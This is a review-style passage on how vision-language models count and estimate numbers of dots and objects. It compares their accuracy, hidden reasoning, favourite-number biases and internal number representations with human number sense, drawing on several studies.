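In a third set, the objects stayed the same size but had to fit within an outline of roughly constant length, which crowded the larger arrays. Accuracy hardly changed in either group. However, the answer options were too far apart to show whether the models share people's tendency to judge spread-out dots more numerous than clumped ones. If crowding made 46 objects look like 42, a model would still choose 46.

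The appearance of the objects had a clearer effect. The stronger group's accuracy was 77.8% with detailed pictures of apples, butterflies and people, 72.1% with flat silhouettes, 77.7% with coloured dots and 80.9% with grey dots. These differences were all small compared with the differences between models.

Fu and colleagues also asked the question without a list of options, which would have been a better test of Weber's law. They reported no error figures for that version because some answers were cut off before the model gave a number. Allowing longer answers would solve that problem, and the spread of each model's answers at each number would then show whether its precision worsens gradually or breaks down beyond a certain point.

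## What changes when a model counts step by step

The share of exact answers helps to separate counting from a very sharp number sense, because an estimator seldom hits a large number exactly. If estimates of n dots follow Weber's law with a Weber fraction of w, and the observer rounds them to the nearest whole number, then

share of exact answers = 2 × Φ( 0.5 / (w × n) ) − 1

With a Weber fraction of 0.14, an observer would be exactly right 11% of the time for 26 dots and 2% of the time for 150. Setting the share to 80% and solving for w gives

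w = 0.39 / n

which is the Weber fraction an estimator would need to name n dots reliably. For 30 dots it is 0.013, about a tenth of the usual human value.

### How far exact answers reach

Jia and colleagues measured this limit, the largest number of dots up to which at least 80% of answers were exact, for nine models. They calculated it from an accuracy curve smoothed so that it never rises as the number of dots increases. They used 272 images of up to 60 dots, 200 photographs of 8 to 80 objects and 180 photographs of 2 to 10 objects, and added 30 images of 80 to 200 dots for the two strongest Gemini models. In the "direct" condition, the prompt asked for a single number.

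The last column below shows the result of the formula above for each limit. The token counts are medians for direct answers and include only reasoning hidden from the user.

| Model | Limit (95% interval) | Hidden tokens, all images | Hidden tokens, 40 or more dots | Weber fraction an estimator would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 (3–20) | 1,894 | 4,288 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 (6–7) | 0 | 0 | 0.065 |
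| Grok 4.5 | 6 (6–15) | 0 | 1,744 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 (6–9) | 0 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 (4–9) | 122 | 120 | 0.056 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 (3–12) | 128 | 352 | 0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 (6–50) | 0 | 248 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 (50–200) | 482 | 1,294 | 0.0026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 (100–200) | 480 | 1,720 | 0.0026 |

A person with a Weber fraction of 0.14 would have a limit of four dots at a glance, because subitizing ends at four and estimation gives the exact answer only 52% of the time at five. That person would need a number sense more than 50 times sharper to match the two strongest Gemini models by estimating. The models are far more likely to be counting. Gemini 3.7 Flash's hidden tokens support this explanation, since it wrote more of them as the arrays grew, just as people take longer to count more dots.

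However, long reasoning doesn't guarantee a good count. Grok 4.20 wrote the most and had the lowest limit. That limit is uncertain, because the model saw only four ordinary arrays at each number tested, so one or two mistakes could change it a lot. Grok 4.20 gave exact answers for 66% of the 50 images of dots that all nine models saw, compared with 36% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had a higher limit.

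Models found objects in photographs much harder to count than black dots on a white background. With 8 to 80 objects in view, the best model gave exact answers for 52% of the photographs, and the two strongest Gemini models fell to about 20% when there were more than 60 objects. Whatever procedure works on the dots fails more often when objects overlap or vary in size.

### Turning the reasoning off

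If hidden counting produces the exact answers, turning it off should lower the limit. Jia and colleagues repeated the direct condition with reasoning off for two models. The limit fell from 7 to 2 for GPT-5 mini and from 7 to 4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Overall accuracy changed less consistently. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 58% to 38% on dots but rose from 12% to 19% on the photographs with many objects. Flash-Lite's small changes could all be due to chance. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no setting that turned off its hidden reasoning. At its lowest setting it still wrote a median of 500 hidden tokens, about as many as before, so its limit of 120 in that test doesn't show what it could do at a glance.

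The models that certainly wrote no reasoning were therefore reliable up to somewhere between two and seven dots, which is close to the human limit of four. Claude Sonnet 5 is a possible exception, with a limit of 20 even though it used no hidden reasoning for 90% of its direct answers. The interval around that limit starts at 6, so it may not really differ from the other models. But Qwen2.5-VL 72B also gave the exact number for most sets of five to ten objects in Testolin and colleagues' tests, so some models can probably give exact answers beyond the subitizing range without writing out any reasoning.

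The blog post *How AI Counts Things* describes a similar test of Grok on one set of dot pictures. With reasoning off, Grok answered 25 for every picture of 24 to 31 objects. With reasoning on, its answers rose with the true number, although they were still a little low and clustered on certain values. This comparison is cleaner than the one between thinking and instruct models in the squares-and-circles study because it used the same model and pictures throughout, but it covers only one model and a narrow range of numbers.

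### Counting in words

When Jia and colleagues told models to think step by step, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 36% to 58% on the shared dot images and from 23% to 41% on the photographs with many objects. Both Qwen models got worse on dots. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 52% to 22%, and its average error grew from 5 dots to about 72. No image in that set had more than 60 dots, so some of its counts must have been far too high.

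Gemini 3.7 Flash also did worse on the largest arrays when it counted in visible text, and its limit fell from 150 dots to 80. Jia and colleagues read its 30 step-by-step answers for arrays of 80 to 200 dots and found two methods. In six answers the model tallied the dots row by row, and all six were exact. In the other 24 it divided the image into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added the estimates. Eight of these 24 answers were exact, and the average across all 24 was 7.2 dots too low.

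The row-by-row method may owe part of its success to easier pictures, since half of the large arrays were near-regular grids with rows to follow. Still, the shortfall is what adding up regional estimates would be expected to produce. Take 120 dots divided into eight regions of 15, and an observer with a Weber fraction of 0.14. Each regional estimate has a standard deviation of 2.1. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the total has a standard deviation of

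2.1 × √8 ≈ 5.9

compared with 16.8 for a single estimate of all 120 dots. Random errors partly cancel, but a consistent bias does not. If every region comes out one dot low, the total is eight dots low.

This method would also break Weber's law. If the observer keeps the regions at m dots and uses more of them as the array grows, there are n/m regions, and the standard deviation of the total is

w × m × √(n/m) = w × √(m × n)

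so it grows with the square root of n. Four times as many dots would double the scatter instead of quadrupling it. A counter who skips each dot with the same small probability would show the same square-root growth. The spread of answers could therefore reveal a piecewise count even when the reasoning is hidden.

Grok's written reasoning in *How AI Counts Things* shows how such a shortfall arises. For a picture of 26 dots, it listed regions of four, five, six, five and three dots and correctly added them to get 23, so the mistake was in the region counts. The post attributes the mistake to dots lost at the boundaries, but the totals alone can't show whether they were lost there or inside the regions. The post also points out that people split up crowded patterns, as Solstad and colleagues found.

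The post reports tests of four reasoning models, with 40 trials per model for each of six numbers of dots. All 240 of GPT-5.5's answers were exact. An estimator would need a Weber fraction below 0.008 to name 26 dots correctly even 99% of the time. The post rightly calls GPT-5.5's result the least human of the four, since people's answers for crowded displays vary and include errors.

### Pointing at each item

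Children learning to count make fewer mistakes when they touch or point at each object. Jia and colleagues gave models a similar aid. The model outputs coordinates, a simple program draws a numbered mark at each one, and the model receives the marked image before it continues or answers. The program cannot detect objects, so the model has to locate them itself.

Marking had mixed effects. On the shared dot images, Flash-Lite's share of exact answers rose from 36% to 50%, and its limit on the main set of dot arrays rose from 7 to 20. GPT-5 mini's share fell from 48% to 18%, and three other models also got clearly worse. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, four of the nine models scored higher, but only Qwen3-VL-32B's gain, from 66% to 79%, was too large to attribute to chance. Marking did not reliably help any model on the photographs with many objects.

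Much of this depended on how accurately the models placed their marks. Even among the marks that the researchers could match to an object, GPT-5 mini's marks were typically about 4% of the image's width from the object's centre. In a dot image, that is 31 pixels, more than the width of a dot. Gemini 3.7 Flash's typical error was about one pixel. The less accurate models also placed many marks on empty background.

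The marks make it possible to test whether a model uses them to count or just adds them to an estimate. After a model had placed its first marks, the program secretly removed one. Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it in 84% of runs and Flash-Lite in 57%, and their final answers matched the number of visible marks in 84% and 87% of runs, respectively. These two models mostly took their answers from the marks. GPT-5 mini replaced the missing mark in only 33% of runs.

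The results for different dot layouts support the same conclusion. When Flash-Lite marked the dots, it was right for 90% of near-regular arrays, 79% of random ones and 71% of clustered ones. When it didn't mark them, the order reversed, and it was right for 51%, 58% and 67% respectively. Regular rows make it easier to keep your place, which matters for counting but not for a quick estimate.

A model does not always count by marking alone, though. When the program allowed only one mark per step, Gemini 3.7 Flash left 68% of the dots unmarked but still gave the exact number for 85% of arrays. It must have reached most of those answers another way, probably in its hidden reasoning.

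In *Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mi and colleagues (2025) compared three prompts that demand increasingly explicit counting. In the first, they asked the model only for a number. In the second, they asked it to give every object a unique label, and in the third, to locate each object with a box, label it and add up the boxes. The clearest results came from computer-generated scenes of 8 to 40 simple solids.

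On those scenes, the most explicit prompt greatly improved the accuracy of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude gave exact answers for 61% of scenes with its best prompt. Its average over all three prompts was about 27%, which implies an average of about 9% for the other two. Gemini reached 80% with its best prompt and averaged about 52% with the others. GPT-5 stayed near 21% with every prompt.

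These figures suggest different procedures. If the scenes were spread evenly from 8 to 40 objects, an estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.1 would be exact for about 20% of them and miss by 1.9 on average. GPT-5 was exact for 21% and missed by 2.1 on average. The match is rough because GPT-5 tended to overestimate crowded scenes, but its overall precision was close to that of a person with a good number sense.

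Gemini's best results look more like mostly correct counts that sometimes skip or repeat several objects than like estimates. An estimator precise enough to be right 80% of the time would almost always be off by just one when it was wrong, but Gemini's wrong answers were off by two on average.

### Colour and overlap

Making items easier to tell apart should help a model that counts more than one that estimates. *How AI Counts Things* reports a small test in which Grok, with reasoning on, was given five arrangements of 26 dots, first in one colour and then with neighbouring dots coloured as groups. Its answers centred on about 23 for the plain versions. For the coloured versions, it counted each colour in turn and reached 26 in all five layouts. A second model also improved.

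The colours could have helped by providing clear boundaries between regions or by making individual dots easier to refer to. Scattering the same colours at random would help distinguish these explanations, because it would remove the boundaries but keep the variety of colours.

Hou and colleagues found that variety alone improves accuracy. Averaged over the three prompts, Gemini gave exact answers for 69% of scenes with mixed colours and 54% of scenes in one colour. Varied shapes had a similar effect. By contrast, arrays of mixed colours look slightly less numerous to people who estimate at a glance.

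*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) tested people and models on the same images of one to eight irregular shapes. The shapes were either separate or heavily overlapping, and either all one colour or each a different colour. Budny and colleagues propose that models fail where people have to move their attention from item to item. The table gives the share of exact answers. The first two model rows average the same four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The third averages o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

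| Observer | Separate, one colour | Separate, different colours | Overlapping, one colour | Overlapping, different colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 70% | 72% |
| Models, answer only | 85% | 91% | 44% | 62% |
| Same models, step by step | 89% | 96% | 41% | 61% |
| Reasoning models | 96% | 99.7% | 44% | 72% |

Writing out the steps helped models count separate shapes but not overlapping ones. Budny and colleagues suggest that a model can keep track in text only if it can describe each item uniquely, as in "the red one, the blue one". Varying the shapes' colours had almost no effect on people but raised the models' accuracy on overlapping shapes by 18 points, even without written steps.

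Neither writing out more reasoning nor enlarging the images made up for the difficulty of telling overlapping shapes apart. With eight overlapping shapes of one colour, people were right 74% of the time and reasoning models 9%. When o3 could crop and enlarge the images, it scored perfectly on eight separate shapes but only 10% on eight overlapping shapes of the same colour.

The longer people took, the less accurate the models were, with a correlation of −0.97 in the counting task. This supports the proposal less than it seems to, because both measures change steadily as the number of shapes rises and would correlate strongly even if they had unrelated causes. Overlap also makes edges harder to see, and people's accuracy dropped by almost 30 points, so the models' failures may come partly from difficulty seeing the shapes and not from a lack of step-by-step attention.

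With photographs, too, models seem to benefit more from re-examining the image than from writing out more reasoning. *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about particular objects in scenes crowded with similar ones, including 400 questions that involved counting. Cropping the image to the relevant region consistently helped, but step-by-step prompting did not reliably help.

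### What a timed display does

People cannot tell at a glance exactly how many dots are in an array of 100 or more. A strong model's success on such arrays is therefore evidence that it counts well, but it does not show how well the model could judge number without counting.

With people, experimenters can separate estimating from counting by controlling how long the dots stay in view. A masked display of 100 milliseconds prevents people from looking back at the dots to check or continue a count, although Solstad and colleagues showed that it does not stop every strategy. Experimenters can also lengthen the display step by step. If accuracy barely changes, people are estimating, and if they can give the exact number for larger and larger sets, they are counting.

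In all of these tests, the image stays available to the model throughout. Hou and colleagues compare their number-only prompt to human estimation under time pressure, but an instruction to give one number doesn't prevent hidden reasoning, as the token counts for direct answers show. Turning reasoning off comes closer to that time pressure, but it doesn't limit access to the image. The people in Budny and colleagues' experiment worked as quickly as they could, but they had no fixed viewing time and were told to count, so that experiment compares human counting with model counting.

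An experimenter with an open model could more closely approximate a brief flash by letting the model process the image once and then blocking its access to the image while it writes. Varying how much the model can reason afterward would show how much of the count it can do from what it has retained. The test would still differ from a human glance, because the model would have received every part of the image at full resolution, while a person sees most of a briefly flashed array with coarser peripheral vision.

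## Answers that cluster on mid-range and favourite numbers

Suppose a model sees images of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 dots and always answers 30. Its response slope is zero, its answers are in the middle of the range, and it repeats one number. These patterns are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others.

The slope describes a model's average answers, so it can be flat even if the model rarely gives the same answer twice. A model that favours the middle of the options would pick 30 from a list running from 10 to 50, and 60 from a list running from 20 to 100. A favourite number stays the same when the list changes, and it need not be near the middle. A model can have favourite numbers and still have a slope of exactly 1, for example if it answers only 10, 30 or 50, is correct when it sees those numbers of dots, and splits its answers evenly between the two nearest favourites when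 it sees 20 or 40.

GPT-4o's preference for middle values in the squares-and-circles study by Montero and colleagues could be an example of any of these patterns. The ten percentage bands never changed, so answers near 50% were both in the middle of the options and close to a familiar round number.

### Grok and the number 25

The clearest case of one repeated number comes from the blog post *How AI Counts Things*, which tested Grok, Gemini and Llama in a fast mode without reasoning. Grok's most common answer was 25 for every true count from 25 to 35. Gemini's and Llama's most common answers also stayed the same over several true counts, but over shorter ranges before increasing.

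People round their estimates too, but ordinary rounding would not produce such a long plateau. Someone with accurate impressions who rounds to the nearest five would switch from 25 to 30 at 28 dots and to 35 at 33 dots. They would answer 25 for both 25 and 35 dots only if both impressions fell between 22.5 and 27.5. Their impressions would then rise by at most five while the true number rose by ten, a slope of no more than 0.5. Either Grok's impressions also rose too slowly, or its favourite numbers were much more than five apart.

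The plateau describes only Grok's most common answer, 25. Its average answer could still have risen, so the plateau does not prove a slope of zero. In the post's comparison of Grok with reasoning on and off, the pictures contained 24 to 31 objects, so 25 was near the bottom of the range rather than the middle. With reasoning on, Grok often answered 22 for pictures at the low end of that range, which is fewer objects than any picture contained.

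### Favourite counts in video

Most counting tests would not reveal these favourite numbers because they contain few large counts. In *CountVideoBench*, Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine video benchmarks with counting questions and found a median true count of five or less in every one. A model that answered 30 whenever the true count was between 25 and 35 would lose almost no accuracy on these benchmarks.

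Their own benchmark has 2,600 computer-generated videos, 100 for each of 26 numbers between 5 and 50. Most of the numbers come in runs, such as 18 to 22 and 28 to 32, so that a favourite number stands out from its neighbours. Each video shows cubes or spheres of one colour that stay still while the camera turns. Sixteen models received ten frames from each video and gave free-form answers.

To measure how concentrated a model's answers were, Chapus and colleagues used perplexity, which converts the frequencies of the answers into an effective number of different answers. If a model gives answer k on a share p(k) of videos, then

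perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σ p(k) × log₂ p(k)

A model that divides its answers equally among eight numbers has a perplexity of 8. The table compares five of the models with two imaginary observers.

| Observer | Exact answers | Within 10% | Average miss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 26.8% | 56.3% | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.0% | 38.2% | 15.8 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.7% | 47.7% | 3.4 | 17.7 |
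| GPT-5.4 | 25.7% | 70.5% | 1.7 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.6% | 55.3% | 3.1 | 38.9 |
| Always answers 25 | 0% | 0% | 12.7 | 1 |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 0 | 26 |

LLaVA-Video-7B gave one of five answers (20, 30, 50, 12 or 10) on about 80% of videos, and it never answered 40. It was right on 95% of videos with 20 objects and 94% with 50, but on none with 40. It was exactly right on 26.8% of videos overall, and about 14 of those percentage points came from the five numbers. Its high scores at 20 and 50 therefore don't show that it could count that many objects.

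LLaVA-Video-7B's answers still depended on the videos. They were off by 3.7 on average, while always answering 25 would have given an average error of 12.7. The model seems to have roughly estimated the number of objects and then answered with a nearby favourite number. These favourites were spread from near the bottom of the range to the very top, so they did not reflect a mid-range bias.

The two strongest commercial models had weaker favourites, and these were not round numbers. Over the 2,600 videos, GPT-5.4 answered 39 on at least 126 more videos than any other number from 37 to 41, and it avoided 30. Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured 36, although no video contained 36 objects. Both models had low exact scores, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro exactly counted 100 or more dots in still images in tests by Jia and colleagues. In most of the videos, though, at least one object left the frame, so a model had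 to combine several views. Chapus and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut a long count short if the cap included hidden reasoning.

Twenty people who saw the same ten frames gave exact answers for 90.8% of a sample of 104 videos. Their accuracy fell smoothly from about 99% for the smallest sets to 74% for 50 objects, and they had no favourite numbers. They could pause and take as long as they liked, so they were counting. This shows that the scenes are countable, but people who had only a glance might well have favoured round numbers.

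The wording of the question affected how often models answered with their favourite numbers. When Chapus and colleagues asked for "the total number" of objects, NVILA-15B's accuracy fell from 59% to 3% on videos with 40 objects and from 54% to 14% on those with 30, but rose on those with 10, 12 and 20. No wording made the answers spread out evenly. Under all three wordings tested, none of the three models gave a correct answer for any video with 21, 22, 29, 31, 38, 39, 41 or 42 objects.

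### A weak signal from the image

A model might give its favourite numbers because its vision encoder passes on little information about how many objects an image contains. Many vision-language models use an encoder from CLIP, a model that learns to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. In *Can CLIP Count Stars?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested nine versions of CLIP with number words and images of randomly placed circles.

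They first measured how similar the embeddings of 25 quantity words, covering 0 to 100, were to those of "fewer" and "more". If CLIP ordered quantities sensibly, small numbers should be closer to "fewer" and large ones to "more". But "zero" was the closest word to both, and similarity rose and fell irregularly across the other words, in much the same way in all nine versions of CLIP. Images with different numbers of circles had nearly the same embedding. Two larger versions separated the images better, but the images' similarity to "fewer" and to "more" still followed the same trend.

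Zhang and colleagues call this a quantity bias. They attribute it to a shortage of training data that mentions quantities, and to a training method that lets CLIP match a picture of circles to the word "circles" without encoding how many there are. Both causes are plausible, but the researchers did not vary either one.

Zhang and colleagues compared embeddings and did not ask CLIP for counts, so their evidence does not show that predicted counts concentrate on a few frequent values, as Chapus and colleagues describe it. A weak number signal could explain why a model relies on something other than the image, but not why one model outputs 25 and another 20 or 50. Small distances between embeddings also don't prove that the number is missing from them, since a later stage could amplify a small but consistent difference.

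### Familiar objects and their usual number

A model's wrong answers are much easier to predict when the objects are familiar. For *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered pictures of things with a well-known number of parts. They gave birds a third leg, added a fourth stripe to an Adidas-style logo and removed one piece from a chessboard. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been correct for the unaltered versions.

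The average of 17.05% includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which models scored about 51%, close to chance. The average was 11.4% for the six counting tasks alone and 2.1% for questions about animal legs.

In these errors, models gave the expected number whether it was too high or too low, so they were not being pulled toward the middle. They answered two for a bird's legs, 13 for the stripes of the American flag and 32 for the pieces on a full chessboard. The expectation can also come from the picture itself. In grids where the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, 43% of answers about one cell that broke the pattern matched the number the pattern implied.

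Removing the background from the pictures raised accuracy by 21 percentage points and cut the share of expected answers by about 41 points, so part of the bias towards those answers came from recognising the scene. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of error in 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones, and 77% of the errors on altered pictures gave the usual number. When people saw each picture for a few seconds, their majority answer was right for 97.5% of the altered ones.

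A model that wrongly answers "two legs" could still be making a sensible guess because it cannot count the legs. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing models up to 32 example pictures with correct answers before the question. Each answer appeared equally often in the examples. With 16 examples, the largest version of Qwen3-VL gained 29.4 points on animals with an unusual number of legs. A few examples cannot give a model a new visual ability, so it must already have been able to count many of those legs.

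Vo and colleagues had found that examples of altered animals did not help, but they used different models and set up their examples differently. Alongside the gain, accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 6.3 points.

Examples did not reliably help with sets of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no familiar object suggests an answer, and accuracy fell for sets of 10 and 15. Dot arrays are much more like these shapes than three-legged birds. The errors on familiar objects are therefore good evidence that training can make a model strongly expect a particular number, but they only weakly support the idea that such an expectation causes the errors on dots.

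### BayesBench

The human pull toward the middle depends on the range of stimuli in an experiment. Ma and colleagues looked for a similar dependence in models using BayesBench, a set of four estimation tasks they released in December 2025. Models estimated the ratio of two line lengths, the position of a marker on a line, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks came as text, images, or both. None of the four tests number estimation.

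Each task had three sessions, with overlapping short, medium and long ranges. The same value could therefore be large in one session and small in the next, as in Hollingworth's experiment with cardboard squares. Before each trial, the model received a record of earlier stimuli and its own answers to them, because it had no other way to learn the range.

Ma and colleagues fitted each model's answers with a formula derived earlier for human observers, which treats an answer as a weighted average of an impression and a prior. The fitted weight on the prior, w, equals 1 minus the response slope. In one line-ratio experiment, Llama-4 Maverick's answers shifted toward the centre of the range much as people's do.

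Since drift toward any fixed anchor gives the same straight line, Ma and colleagues also checked whether w changed as the Bayesian account predicts. They made five changes that should each raise it:

- telling the model that the data were noisy and that it should act as a Bayesian observer
- stating the range of recent values
- blurring every image
- blurring the images more and more over the session
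- lengthening the record of earlier trials to 20

A model scored +1 when w rose or stayed the same and −1 when it fell. It scored 0 if w exceeded 0.9, because its answers then barely depended on the stimulus. The highest possible score was 5 per task and 15 in total.

| Model | Line ratio | Marker position | Path distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
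| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

All nine totals are positive, but only two models come close to the maximum. The score combines blur, context and instructions, and it counts the direction of each shift but not its size. A weight that doesn't move earns a full point. This may inflate the scores of accurate models, whose weight starts near zero and has little room to fall.

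Two more specific results are easier to interpret. When the line-ratio task came as both text and image, many models relied less on the image once it was blurred. When the prompt stated a range for recent values, answers moved toward that range, even when Ma and colleagues had deliberately made it misleading, which increased errors. The models were clearly sensitive to context, but the record of earlier trials contained the model's own answers as text, so some of the drift could come from repeating recent numbers rather than weighing a noisy impression against a prior.

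Ma and colleagues also gave people the four tasks, with only the constant blur and the longer history as variations. The strongest models made errors as small as people's or smaller. Regression toward the middle disappears when a model is accurate. If every answer equals the true value, the slope is 1 and the fitted weight is 0, whatever the model would do with a worse image. So when a model counts dots exactly, the lack of a pull toward the middle is not evidence about how it handles uncertainty.

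### What could cause the clustering

The explanations for clustered answers predict different results when an experimenter changes one part of the test. If the cause is a learned prior, the prediction depends on whether the model learned it in training or from earlier trials, because only a prior learned from earlier trials can adjust to the range of numbers in the experiment.

| Explanation | Range of stimuli moves | Answer options change | Image gets worse |
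|---|---|---|---|
| Prior from earlier trials | Answers drift toward the new middle | Little change | Stronger pull to the middle of the range |
| Prior from training | Pull stays on the same values | Little change | Stronger pull to the same values |
| Frequent number words | Same favourites | Same favourites, if still on offer | More answers on the favourites |
| Few large counts in training images | Errors grow once the range includes large numbers | Little change | Errors begin at smaller numbers |
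| Random guessing | Guesses stay the same | Guesses spread over the new options | More guesses |
| Answer format | Little change | Bunching moves or disappears | More reliance on the options |

Researchers have tested the image-quality predictions mostly on properties other than number. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models named the colour of recoloured objects, such as a purple banana. As the colour faded from the photograph, five of the six became more biased toward the object's usual colour. Naming the object in the question reduced the number of correct answers by 6 to 12% on clean images and by 10 to 36% at an intermediate level of fading, as expected if the models rely on a prior from training.

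Blurring can also weaken a prior by hiding the object that triggers it. In CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the counted parts, and the share of answers that gave the usual number fell by 4.8 percentage points. Blurring a whole picture changes both the evidence and the prior, and the two effects could partly cancel. Dot arrays avoid this complication because they contain no familiar object.

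Models may favour answers such as 10, 20 and 25 because the words for those numbers are common. *CAPTURe* (2025), which tested counting when a black box hid part of a pattern, reports that InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL answered 5 and 10 too often. It explains this by citing research showing that round numbers are unusually common in online text. GPT-4o answered 8, 9, 10 and 12 too often, which *CAPTURe* links to everyday groupings such as a dozen and to numbers that form a grid. Many of the patterns were grids, so favouring numbers that form a grid may have been a reasonable way to complete them.

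Frequency alone explains the video results poorly. Forty is a common round number, yet LLaVA-Video-7B never used it, and 39 is hardly more common than 30. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found a similar mismatch outside counting. When 105 language models each named one member of a category, the most popular answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of 96 categories. For vegetables, models answered "carrot" far more often than "potato", although "potato" is the more frequent word.

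A shortage of large counts in training data would explain why models underestimate large arrays. Fu and colleagues' finding that underestimation began at higher numbers in stronger models fits this explanation, but a general improvement in counting would have the same effect. Scarcity doesn't explain why LLaVA-Video-7B did well at 50 and failed completely at 40, unless 50 is much more common in captions. Researchers could test the explanation properly by training two copies of a model on images that differ only in how often large counts appear.

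Random guessing can flatten a slope, but it does not explain the clearest favourites, because LLaVA-Video-7B usually chose a favourite near the true number and a random guess would be unrelated to it. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, examined how language models choose without evidence by computing the exact probability of each answer to a request for a random whole number. After instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into an assistant, models almost never chose multiples of ten or the ends of the range. Most chose 7 between 1 and 10, and the most common favourite between 1 and 100 was 42.

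These differ from the favourites in the dot and video tests, which included 10, 20, 25 and 30. The comparison is imperfect, since Ansari tested models on text alone and asking for a random number encourages an answer that looks random. Still, models don't have one set of favourite numbers for every uncertain answer. Before instruction tuning, the models chose round numbers about as often as others, so some number preferences arise late in training and not directly from word frequencies.

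The answer format made little difference in CounterCount. Accuracy on altered pictures was 49.5% with four options and 46.8% when models completed a sentence, and the familiar object's usual number made up 39% of answers in both formats, so the bias towards that number doesn't depend on a list of options. The format may matter more for dot arrays, where weak models in Fu and colleagues' tests repeated a few of the listed numbers whatever the image showed.

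When a question states a range, models can give a mid-range answer because of it. In another experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, six models estimated a marker's position from an image and a sentence that placed it within an interval. Depending on the model, between 39% and 78% of answers were exactly the midpoint of the interval. Many of the images were clear enough to allow a better estimate than the midpoint, which is a sensible answer for someone who has read the sentence but can't see the marker. On average, the models gave the image less weight than its reliability warranted.

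This is the best evidence that models choose the middle because it is the middle, but it concerns position. None of these studies changed only the range of dot counts. An experimenter could show a model arrays of 20 to 40 dots in one session and 40 to 60 in another, letting it answer freely and giving it a record of earlier arrays. A prior from earlier trials would lower its answers for 40 dots in the first session and raise them in the second, while a favourite number such as 25 would stay the same in both. Repeating both sessions without the record would show whether any shift depends on what the model has already seen.

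## Where number information is kept and lost inside a model

When a model answers 25 for an array of 35 dots, its internal activity may contain too little information about the number of dots, or the information may be there but fail to reach the answer. Researchers can rarely tell which from the answers alone. With open models, they can look for the number in the internal activity, usually by a method called linear probing.

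### What a probe can show

To build a probe, researchers run the model on many images with known counts and record the vector x that one layer produces for each. They then train a simple classifier on these vectors and leave the model itself unchanged. A linear probe gives each possible count k a score,

score(k) = w(k) · x + b(k)

where w(k) is a list of learned weights and b(k) is a constant, and picks the count with the highest score. If it picks correctly for new images, the layer's activity contains the number in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

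A probe's success does not show that the model worked out the number or uses it. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counting Circuits* that on simple synthetic images, a probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the model has processed the input. For example, if every image shows black dots of one size on white, the total black area is enough to determine the number.

A probe also corrects consistent distortions. If a layer produces nearly the same vector for 40 dots as for 50, a probe trained on the correct counts can still learn the small difference, but it can't recover a difference that random variation has obscured. High probe accuracy is therefore evidence that noise is low, but the representation may still be distorted.

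A gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's is most informative at the final layer, because the model's output layer, like the probe, computes weighted sums of that layer's activity. *RepProbe* (2026) made this comparison for videos of actions repeated up to 20 times. A probe trained on 1,000 clips estimated the number of repetitions far more accurately than the model did, so the final layer contained usable information that the model's answers did not reflect.

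### Counting stones on a Go board

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch so they could control which quantities it had encountered. They first taught its language part to count up to 99 target characters in a text. Then they trained the whole model to count black stones on 19-by-19 Go boards, with never more than 49 black stones on a board, while the text training continued. The boards also held white stones, so the total number of stones was not a reliable clue.

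The finished model counted up to 99 characters and up to 49 black stones perfectly, but it never gave the right number for 50 or more stones.

To test whether the vision encoder had lost information about the stones, Pang and colleagues trained a probe on boards with up to 49 stones, each the size of one image patch. The probe predicted from the vector for each of the 361 positions whether a black stone was there, and they added up the positive predictions. The total stayed essentially exact up to 120 stones.

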